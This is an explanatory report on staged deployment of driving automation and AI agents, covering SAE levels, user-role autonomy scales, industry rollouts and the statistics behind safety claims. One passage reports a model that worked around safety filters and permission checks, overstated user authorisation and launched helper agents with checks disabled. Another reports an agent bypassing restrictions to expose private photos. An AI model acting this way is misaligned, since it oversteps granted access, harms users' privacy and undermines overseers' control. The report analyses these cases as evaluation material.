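# Staged deployment of partially autonomous AI and the evidence needed at each stage

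## What staged deployment is and the levels of autonomy it passes through

Staged deployment means releasing an automated system under tight limits on what it may do alone, then relaxing those limits in steps as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Carmakers use this approach for driving automation, and AI developers use it for agents that write code or act on a user's accounts. An AI agent is software built around a language model that carries out tasks by operating tools such as a web browser or a command line. In both fields, companies often sell a narrower version of the system they ultimately want to build.

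Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, plans to increase autonomy in stages. Its first hands-free feature worked on 150,000 miles of mapped roads. *Rivian Launches 'Universal Hands-Free' Driving—And An AI Assistant* (George, 2025) reported that the successor, Universal Hands-Free, dropped the map restriction and works on about 3.5 million miles of road with clearly painted lines in the United States and Canada. The driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching. Rivian warns owners that the feature will not slow or stop for traffic lights or stop signs and that they should be ready to resume control at all times. In the next stage, Point to Point, the car follows a whole route through city streets, traffic lights and interchanges, still "with driver supervision" (Rivian, 2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *RIVN Stock Jumps Overnight*, the company plans eyes-off driving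 for 2027 and later cars that run with nobody inside, with paid robotaxi rides from 2028. Chief executive RJ Scaringe said that eyes-off driving could let the person in the seat use a phone or read a book, according to the Orange County Business Journal. Most of the industry doubts the 2028 date.

A stage is a period of deployment with fixed limits on conditions, actions, users and supervision. A company can change one limit without changing the others. Rivian expanded a driving feature from 150,000 miles of road to 3.5 million without changing the driver's duty. It also stages deployment by user. Lambert (2026), in *Rivian*, reported that a version of the company's R2 car with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, goes to employees in late 2026 and to customers in 2027. A feature's operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds and weather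 for which a company approves it. For an AI agent, the operating conditions are tools and tasks.

A gate is the decision to let a system pass to the next stage, together with the evidence that decision requires. Point to Point has to pass one gate to reach a small group of owners in late 2026 and another to reach every subscriber in 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Rivian limits point-to-point driving to invite-only testers under NDA* that, for the first group, Rivian invites paying subscribers who use its driving features heavily and have a clean recent safety record. It rechecks them every 30 days and may revoke their access. The testers must use the feature every week, log problems, and share location and camera data, which gives Rivian evidence it can use to decide on the wider release.

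How much evidence a stage produces depends on exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. By June 2026, Rivian owners had used Universal Hands-Free nearly 4 million times over more than 14 million miles, or roughly three and a half miles per use, according to Observer's *Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe Bets on R2 As an A.I.-First EV* (2026). A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, so the choice of unit matters. A feature that people engage for short distances looks different per use than per mile, and the risks of driving a mile differ between empty highway and city junctions.

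### Capability and autonomy

A system's capability is what it can do when nothing restricts it, and its autonomy is how much it may do without a person deciding or checking. Suppose a coding agent can solve nearly every problem on a test set but must show its user each command and get approval before running it. It has high capability but low autonomy, and the developer could raise its autonomy without new training by removing the approval step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use a similar example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* to argue that autonomy is a design decision, not an inevitable result of growing capability. They also describe the opposite case, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision.

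Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil draw the same distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), using the example of an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs approval first. They rate an agent once for what it can do and once for what the organisation lets it do. The capability rating sets the highest permission level the agent can have, but the organisation can choose a lower one. It can then widen the agent's permission gradually, or withdraw it, without reassessing the agent's abilities.

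Researchers do not all use "autonomy" this way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats it as a capability, the capacity to operate without external guidance. Under that definition, the coding agent that must wait for approval could still count as highly autonomous, and describing it that way would omit the approval requirement, which is the main fact about its deployment.

### The driving levels

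The common vocabulary for driving automation comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering standards body SAE International issued in 2014 and revised in 2021. It defines six levels, which differ mainly in who watches the road and who is the fallback, meaning the person or system that must make the situation safe when the automation cannot continue.

| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
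|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | Person in the driver's seat, on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System |

Levels 0 to 2 differ in how much of the vehicle's motion the system controls. At Level 1 the system either steers or manages speed, and at Level 2 it does both. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a traffic-jam assistant as an example of Level 2. A Level 4 feature works only under stated operating conditions, while a Level 5 feature works wherever a person could drive.

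SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the vehicle, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 a minute later. Roles are defined by what the designers intended. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, so a feature's level does not show whether people actually watch. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

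Two cars with empty driver's seats can also be at different levels. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is at Level 3 if a worker in a control centre steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, and at Level 4 if the worker sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

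### The change between Levels 2 and 3

Suppliers like to advertise "Level 2-Plus" systems. Wendling rejected the term, saying, "There are no in-betweens!" At Level 2, the driver must deal with a car that cuts in or a load that falls off a truck, whether or not the system gives a warning. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is still Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. A camera therefore monitors the driver's face, and the system turns off if the driver's attention lapses.

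At Level 3 the person becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user, who may look away but must take over on request. Someone reading a book can't take over in an emergency, so the system has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself and hand over only afterwards. It may sometimes pull onto the shoulder unaided, but it is not guaranteed to. Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge without a shoulder, where the person has to get the vehicle to safety. A Level 4 system has to reach safety without that help.

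Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes what a company must prove. When a Level 2 system misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the records show no crash. At Level 3, no driver is expected to catch the same mistake. A good Level 2 crash record reflects both the drivers and the software, so it can hide a system that would be unsafe on its own.

So far carmakers have managed the step only by limiting where and when the system can operate. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022 for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. The American version worked only on approved highways, in daylight and in suitable weather. A later German version reached 95 km/h. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company left the system out of its updated S-Class in 2026, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs, and now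 favours a Level 2 system that handles city junctions and traffic lights while the driver watches. BMW dropped the eyes-off option from its updated 7 Series and also blamed weak demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Such a system also needs extra sensors and redundant brakes and steering. General Motors still plans an eyes-off feature.

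Accounts differ on what Mercedes will do next. Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* reports that the company will skip Level 3 and go on to Level 4, while Auto.cz reports that it is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h. The numbering does not require companies to sell the levels in order. For now, both carmakers seem to have concluded that buyers value driver assistance that works on most roads more than a system that lets them look away on a few.

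### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents is based on the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For example, customers of an online shop might complain that the checkout rejects valid discount codes, and a programmer wants the fault fixed and the fix released to the live site. The model, the tools and the request are the same at every level.

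At level 1, the programmer is the operator. She plans the work, searches the code and decides where the bug is, and the agent completes a line or explains a function when she asks. At level 2, she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She gives the agent the tests and keeps the pricing rules for herself, and she can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

At level 3 she is a consultant, who directs the work but no longer does it. The agent traces the fault, writes a repair and asks her questions that need her knowledge, such as whether a code expires at midnight in the shop's time zone or the customer's. She can pause the agent and request changes, though she may not be able to edit the work directly. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It decides the time-zone question itself,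 tests the repair, and then requests a database password and permission to release. At level 5 she is an observer. The agent repairs, tests and releases, and works around obstacles without her help. She can read a log, but her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

The move from consultant to approver resembles the move from Level 2 to Level 3 in a car, since in both the person stops following the work and relies on the system to ask for help at the right moment. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential, and that disengaged users may approve requests without reading them. Approval is weak supervision if users only glance at requests after they have seen many of them.

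They also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first let it attempt a task alone, then add user involvement round by round until it succeeds. An agent would get a lower level if the task was too hard for it, but also if it stopped because its developer requires approval. Unless the testers log which of these happened, readers can't tell from the level whether the agent was unable to work alone or not allowed to.

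### Where the comparison with driving fails

Zheng and colleagues object that scales modelled on the SAE levels tend to merge technical ability and permission into a single progression. The objection applies even to cars, since a company that sells a Level 3 feature claims both that the driver may look away and that the system can cope when they do. Agents raise a further problem because their tasks vary much more than a car's. Roads vary enormously, but a car always steers, brakes, accelerates and responds to what is around it, and a company can list the conditions in which it may do so. An agent's task is whatever the user types, and what it can affect depends on its tools. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run, but a single new tool that can alter a database would be enough to invalidate the certificate, and they accept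 that any change of tools or environment could do so.

A single session can also mix levels. The agent that repairs the checkout might read files without telling anyone, ask how the codes should behave, and then wait for approval before the release. A car journey can pass through several levels too, but each belongs to a distinct feature that is either on or off, whereas an agent's level can change from one action to the next. One label for the whole product would hide which actions run unchecked, and those actions differ greatly in the damage they can do. A command to an industrial chemical process is harder to undo than a coding agent's commit to a source-control repository, which Zheng and colleagues note is easy to reverse.

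Agents also don't always have a safe way to stop. Pulling over is usually safe when a car's software fails, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave the shop worse off than if it had never begun. The person who has to step in may also not realize it. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

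### Evidence from narrow use for wider use

The best evidence about how a system behaves in wide use comes from wide use, so it does not yet exist when someone has to decide whether to allow that use. The decision to begin each stage must therefore rest on evidence from a narrower stage, which differs from the new one in the very respects the company is about to change.

Drivers were watching throughout Rivian's 14 million miles. The feature they used does not stop for traffic lights, so those miles are poor evidence of how well Point to Point will handle a red light. The early-access programme should help with that, but heavy users with clean safety records are probably more practised and more careful than the subscribers who will follow them in 2027. Neither group can show what happens once the driver looks away. Similarly, a long record of sessions in which programmers approved every command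 reflects the agent and the programmers together, and is weaker evidence about the agent unattended or with a new tool. Where a limit can be raised gradually, as speed and territory can, small steps make it easier to infer performance at the next stage, but permission to stop watching is harder to grant in steps.

Companies and regulators use several kinds of evidence in staged deployment. Before release, engineers test vehicles in simulation and on test tracks, and test AI models on set tasks. In shadow mode, they run the system on real inputs without letting its decisions take effect, and compare those decisions with what people did. During supervised operation, they also record interventions, in which a person takes over, interrupts the system or refuses an action. Once the public has the system, analysts compare crash and incident reports with a baseline, the harm rate of human drivers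 or of an older system in comparable use. In-service monitoring continues after that and can prompt a rollback to narrower limits. Developers may combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

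## How technology built for full autonomy reaches products as narrower features

A company building a car or an agent to work alone can start selling it sooner by restricting it. The company can limit the conditions in which the system works, require a person to supervise it, forbid certain actions or require approval for them, restrict who may use it, or let it act only in emergencies. Most products combine several of these restrictions. Each restriction prevents some kinds of harm but not others, so the evidence the company needs depends on which ones it chooses.

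### Five ways of narrowing a system

Limiting the conditions in which a system operates keeps it away from hazards it may handle badly. General Motors (GM) plans to begin eyes-off driving on highways, where a car rarely meets pedestrians or cross traffic. Other hazards can still appear on an approved road. In *Building the driver of the future* (2026), Rashed Haq, GM's vice president for vehicle autonomy, lists unusual construction layouts, worn lane markings, sudden changes of weather and unpredictable people. The system also has to detect when it is no longer operating in the permitted conditions, for example when rain starts halfway through a journey.

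Supervision adds a second chance to catch each error. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake then gets through every million miles. If engineers improve the software so that it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but drivers relax and catch only 90 out of 100, the rate stays the same. Supervision therefore catches the smallest share of mistakes when the system is reliable enough that people stop paying close attention. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* covers an earlier product that could use websites for people. It describes a "watch mode" in which the user had to supervise the agent on certain sites, and warns that the product's safeguards do not remove all risk.

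A developer can also forbid an action or make the agent ask first. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies set up for their staff need human approval by default before they write or change data, though the agent's builder can change that setting. Such a rule can miss harms its designers didn't list. For example, an agent that may only read data can still expose something private. The agent may also get around the rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of two new releases, describes rare cases in which a model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish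 the user's task.

Restricting who may use a system mainly reduces deliberate misuse. It does less about the system's own mistakes, which vetted users also encounter, and someone who steals an approved account can bypass the restriction. How a company picks its users also matters. Rivian chooses its early testers partly by their driving records, while OpenAI has often released agent features first to its higher-paying subscribers, which limits the number of users but doesn't select the careful ones.

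An emergency-only feature acts when the likely alternative is a crash. A manoeuvre that works four times in five would be intolerable in everyday driving but valuable if the car would otherwise certainly hit something. The main remaining risk is a false alarm, because the software has to look for emergencies during every mile and real ones are rare. If a crash that braking can't prevent threatens once in five million miles, and false alarms are equally frequent, half of all takeovers will happen when the car is in no danger.

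### From Cruise robotaxis to GM's private cars

In 2016 GM paid $581 million for a controlling stake in Cruise, a robotaxi developer. It later projected that Cruise would earn $1 billion a year by 2025. Instead, Cruise accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue, according to *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public. GM cut spending on Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 and California suspended its driverless licence.

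On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work. GM (2024) attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. GM owned about 90% of Cruise and planned to buy the rest, merge Cruise's engineers with its own, and cut spending by more than $1 billion a year. The merged group would start from Super Cruise, GM's hands-free Level 2 system, and work on driver assistance and, eventually, on private cars that drive themselves.

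Cruise contributed its engineers, a simulator, driving models and software for interpreting several kinds of sensor data. It had laid off about a quarter of its workforce after the 2023 crash, but The Next Web's *GM says its autonomous cars will eventually be capable of running as robotaxis too* cites a report that GM has since rehired about 100 former Cruise employees, including some senior managers who returned to their old roles.

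The first planned product is the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV. GM (2025) announced that the car would offer eyes-off driving, beginning on highways. It will combine lidar, radar and cameras. Turquoise lights on the dashboard and outside mirrors will show that the system is active and that the driver may read or answer messages. On the SAE scale, GM is moving from Level 2 to Level 3. The driver will no longer have to supervise constantly, but the system will still be limited to a narrow set of roads and require a person who can take over on request.

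From there GM intends to add main roads and then city centres. *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM* (Harber, 2026) describes a rollout in which engineers validate each set of conditions before moving to the next. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, expects the cars eventually to cover the same territory as a robotaxi company, and told Business Insider that GM could then offer them as robotaxis too. GM would return to the robotaxi market, which it left in 2024, through sales of cars to customers, and would not have to finance a fleet first. Haq adds that some of the sensors, computers and software developed for hands-free driving can also be used for higher levels of automation, which spreads their cost over more vehicles.

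### Tesla's emergency takeover

Tesla sells a Level 2 system under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. On 4 September 2026 it announced version 14.3.9, which includes Automatic Collision Evasion, a feature that lets FSD switch itself on while a person is driving. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) reported that FSD may do this when a collision is imminent and automatic emergency braking may not be enough. Conventional emergency braking mostly slows the car in a straight line, while Tesla's feature can also steer and accelerate, for instance to change lanes or move onto the shoulder.

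Tesla also limits the manoeuvre to certain conditions. Notebookcheck reports that it works on divided highways below 85 mph when the steering is functioning and no pedestrians or cyclists are nearby. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek* adds that the road must not be wet or slippery. During the manoeuvre, the accelerator pedal briefly stops working, and a light press on the brake slows the car without cancelling the takeover. Tesla evidently wants to stop a panicking driver from undoing the escape, but reducing the driver's control also makes a false alarm harder to correct.

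FSD can also take over when the cabin camera detects a badly distracted driver, or when the driver seems to have switched FSD off by accident. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that this works at roughly 36 to 137 km/h and is not confined to controlled-access highways. The software is then supervising the driver, which reverses the usual arrangement. But FSD is still a Level 2 system once it is driving, so its fallback is the driver whose inattention triggered it. The car sounds an alert and prompts the driver to take back control. Because the feature can keep driving after the danger has passed, it does not fit well under SAE's exemption for momentary interventions.

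Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) reported in October that the feature had begun shipping a few weeks earlier. At launch, Tesla had not published how often it expected the system to intervene or how it would handle false alarms. Outsiders would need this information most, and videos of avoided crashes can't provide it. A useful evaluation would count every takeover, judge whether a crash was really coming, and check whether drivers pay less attention once they know the car may intervene.

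### One Anthropic model released as two products

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one language model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but their safeguards differ. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic began with life scientists and said that relaxed cybersecurity safeguards would follow. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain organisations in the United States had access at launch.

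Anthropic made this split because it judged that the unrestricted model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Blocking the relevant answers for the public lets Anthropic sell the model's other abilities, such as coding and office work, without waiting for a version that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

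Customers can also use Mythos 5.1 through a product that limits it to one job. Claude Security, which is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers get some of the benefit of the less restricted model but can't give it arbitrary tasks.

Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block largely the same risky requests as those of its predecessor, Fable 5, which came out in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model without the reasoning ability to fulfil them. Software classifiers decide which requests are risky. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's classifiers cautiously and accepts that they will block some harmless work, although less often than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic found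 no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards. It lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps attackers exploit flaws as well as programmers fix them.

### Consent rules for Muse and dots

Personal agents pose a different problem because their ordinary work is acting on someone's accounts. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can browse, fill in forms, negotiate and keep working after the user closes the app. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Users choose which apps it can access and what it can do in each, so they could let it read their mail but not send any. They can also inspect a log of its past and planned actions.

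A second agent, called Sentinel, runs separately on the same cloud computer and controls Muse's access to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse proposes an action and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people who face constant requests start approving them by reflex, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised and asks about the sensitive ones. Safety therefore depends on Sentinel sorting actions correctly, because the user never sees an action that it wrongly classes as routine.

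Meta had delayed the launch in April to work on security. BOL News, retelling a Reuters report, quotes Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, as saying that the extra work helped Muse "cross the threshold" of minimum safety for release, though he added that nobody could guarantee it would never make a mistake. In launch week, employees were still reporting failures on internal message boards. One wrote that Muse, when asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, had got around its restrictions and exposed a user's private iCloud photos. Requiring approval before emails and purchases would not have prevented this, because the harm came from access to the photos.

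OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots on 29 September. CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had held back a more advanced model the day before. A dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, it comes with rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can write their own.

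The rules are stricter when nobody has given the dot a task. It may look through connected apps for useful information and save private notes, but according to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot's research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a computer. A user's custom rules cannot lift those limits. The notes also pose a risk, because disconnecting an app stops further reading but does not erase what the dot has saved, and at launch users could not view or edit individual memories.

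OpenAI soon widened the permissions. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that from 13 November dots could complete purchases for adult Pro subscribers in the United States, with a face or fingerprint check each time. The check shows who approved the purchase, but not whether they read the details. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to cheaper subscriptions and to Europe. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reported that OpenAI also made dots less likely to ask again for permission a user had already given. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* describes a further plan to let users set spending limits and approve kinds of purchase in advance.

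### Which evidence carries over

GM describes its eyes-off system as a combination of two proven foundations, Cruise and Super Cruise. It cites Cruise's five million driverless miles as training data for its AI models, which is a more modest claim than saying they show the new car is safe. A recording of a cyclist swerving around a parked van can help train a model for any car, but the fact that nobody was hurt on that trip is evidence about the particular car, software and street involved. The planned Escalade differs in important ways from both earlier products.

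| | Cruise robotaxi | Super Cruise | Eyes-off Escalade IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Chevrolet Bolt | 23 GM models | Large electric SUV |
| Roads | Mainly city streets | Mainly highways | Highways at first |
| Who watches the road | System | Driver | System |
| Fallback | System | Driver | Driver, on request |

Cruise's driverless miles came mainly from city streets. Super Cruise had logged more than 700 million highway miles when GM announced the Escalade plan, but drivers were watching the road. Neither record includes highway miles in which a customer was free to stop watching.

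The change of vehicle is probably the easiest to deal with. A heavy SUV brakes and turns differently from a small hatchback, but engineers can measure those differences on a test track and adjust the controls. Cruise's knowledge of how pedestrians and other drivers behave does not depend on the car.

Changing sensors is harder, because a model learns from the particular images and distance readings it receives. Haq writes that modern AI models increasingly generalise across vehicles, sensors and places, so they need less retraining, but he doesn't say how much less. GM runs hundreds of data-collection vehicles with sensors close to those planned for production, so it evidently does not regard the old recordings as sufficient. Evidence that the new system can detect a dark tyre on the road at night has to come from the new sensors.

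Highway speeds also require a car to detect obstacles from farther away, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 70 metres from 70 mph, not counting the distance it travels before it starts braking. Evidence that a robotaxi reliably spots obstacles early enough on city streets therefore doesn't show that it can do so on a highway. Some city skills, such as dealing with pedestrians at crossings, will matter little in the Escalade at first but will become relevant again if GM extends the feature into towns.

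Cruise's robotaxi miles reveal more about the software alone than Super Cruise miles do, because nobody was at the wheel to correct the software's mistakes. But a robotaxi never has to return control to a passenger who is answering messages. GM therefore has to find out, without help from the Cruise record, how long that person needs to take over, whether they understand the request and what the car does if they ignore it.

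Evidence of a system's failures carries over to later systems better than evidence of its successes. If a Cruise car once misread a situation, engineers have a reason to test every later system on it, even in a different vehicle. A situation that Cruise handled well needs testing again after a change of sensors or software. Engineers can use the simulator to replay old events with the new system, but Haq concedes that simulation cannot reproduce all the complexity of real driving. In March 2026 GM began a new phase of supervised testing on public roads, which is consistent with a need to gather much of the evidence again.

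The problem can be easier for AI models. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, a test of what Mythos 5.1 knows about biology also shows what Fable 5.1 could disclose if its safeguards failed. A test of the safeguards, however, applies only to the product that has them. Anthropic therefore chooses which version to evaluate based on the question, and states in its system card which version it used.

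An agent can change while its developer is still collecting evidence about it. By December OpenAI had expanded the family of models behind dots, so some of the evidence it had gathered since September came from different software. Users' decisions to approve or reject purchases could still help OpenAI decide whether to let dots buy things without asking each time. If users reject one proposed purchase in fifty because the dot chose the wrong item, that rate is a rough estimate of how often dots would make wrong orders without approval. The estimate will be too low if people approve purchases without reading them, and it may not hold once they start trusting dots with purchases they used to make themselves.

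## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

Suppose that users check 300 purchases proposed by an AI agent and find no errors. The agent's error rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 purchases without a mistake about three times in four. A clean record only rules out failure rates high enough that a failure would almost certainly have appeared. Companies that want to give a system more autonomy often have a clean record for the worst harms, because a system that kept causing them would not be considered for the next stage.

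### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, where a trial may be a task, a session or a mile. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 300 purchases without a failure, the exact bound is 0.99% and the rule gives 1%. For ten trials, the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%, so the rule is best used for runs of about 30 or more.

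The 95% confidence level means that if the agent's true error rate were above 1%, fewer than five in every 100 runs of 300 purchases would be free of errors. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely each rate seemed beforehand. Claiming the same bound with higher confidence requires a longer run. After n purchases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence and about 0.7/n at 50%.

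Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take roughly 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

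The claim that a car matches human drivers is also the easiest to support. Measuring a car's death rate to within 20%, or showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate, takes billions of miles. The mileage in the last row of the table gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
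|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the real improvement in the death rate were 5%, the last of these claims would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock consider even such figures optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human baseline were fixed and known. But many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then was about 1.20 in 2024.

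The 12.5-year figure assumes a test fleet of 100 cars. A feature in customers' cars accumulates miles far faster, although drivers supervised all 700 million of Super Cruise's miles.

A shorter record supports a much weaker claim. Driving 380,000 miles without a serious crash supports only the claim that a fleet's serious crash rate is below one per 127,000 miles. The human figures above equal one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. A fleet that injured people twice as often as human drivers would still have a better than even chance of driving 380,000 miles without injuring anyone.

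### From the bound to the size of the next stage

The rule of three also gives a limit on how fast to expand a deployment. After n tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of m tasks could produce up to 3m/n failures on average. That is at most one expected failure if the next stage has n/3 tasks, and up to 30 if it has 10n.

If a coding agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a serious error, its record is consistent with at most one serious error, on average, over the next 1,000 tasks. If the developer instead lets it do another 30,000, the same record is consistent with as many as 30. These figures are upper limits on the harm that the record doesn't rule out, and the true number may well be zero in both cases.

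If the true failure rate equals the upper bound, one failure is expected in those 1,000 tasks, and the chance of at least one is 63%. To keep that chance below 10%, the developer would have to stop at about 105 tasks. How many failures are tolerable depends on the damage they do. A developer might accept thirty faulty edits that a programmer can reverse, but not the deletion of one customer database. The developer can choose a tolerable expected number of failures, F, and limit the stage to F × n/3 tasks.

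If no stage has a failure, this rule with F = 1 lets the total number of tasks grow by a third at each stage. Going from 3,000 tasks to 30,000 takes eight stages, and reaching three million takes 24. A popular agent might get through the early stages in hours, so most of the delay would come from finding out whether the tasks succeeded. Some errors surface weeks later, for example when someone opens a damaged file. Reviewers also miss some, and if they notice only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

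### When the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in the next. In real use, they seldom are. If 30 customers each asked the coding agent for nearly the same report 100 times, its 3,000 tasks may amount to little more than 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption of independence. Its model uses a separate probability for a failure that directly follows another failure, and the assessor states how confident they are that failures cluster.

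A driverless car makes many decisions a minute, and these are even more closely connected. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that allows or overrides each manoeuvre the main software proposes. They treat the monitor's decisions as independent but accept that this is at best an approximation. They also examine records that count failures without giving their type. Four errors in 50,000 decisions, for example, might be four needless interventions or four missed hazards, which are far more dangerous. They found that even assuming the worst about such records can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

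A clean record can also come from easy conditions. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, list "easy" miles among the threats to any road-testing campaign. Suppose a fleet drives 300,000 clean miles, of which 3,000 are in rain. The upper bound on the failure rate is one per 100,000 miles for the whole record, but one per 1,000 for rain alone. A company moving to a wetter city needs the figure for rain. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposed method for assessing the machine-learning components of such systems, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation.

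Some hazards will not appear in the record. If 100 kinds of dangerous situation each arise on average once per 100 million miles, a developer who records 100 million miles will on average see 63 of them and miss 37. Even if engineers fix every problem they saw, a car will meet one of the remaining 37 about once every 2.7 million miles. Koopman and Wagner cite this as a reason why a large road-testing programme without incidents can leave serious doubt about rare events.

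Software updates are the biggest practical problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Under a strict reading, a developer with 100 cars and a monthly update would collect about 1.8 million miles on each version. If those miles were failure-free, they would bound the failure rate at one per 600,000 miles, but American roads average about one death per 92 million miles. A serious failure adds to the problem because the developer will change the software in response, and the earlier miles will then have come from a different version.

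A looser reading is possible if a simple backup system provides most of the safety and stays the same while the main software changes, because the combined failure rate might then stay roughly constant. But new driving software makes different mistakes, and the backup may be worse at catching them.

### What prior evidence can add

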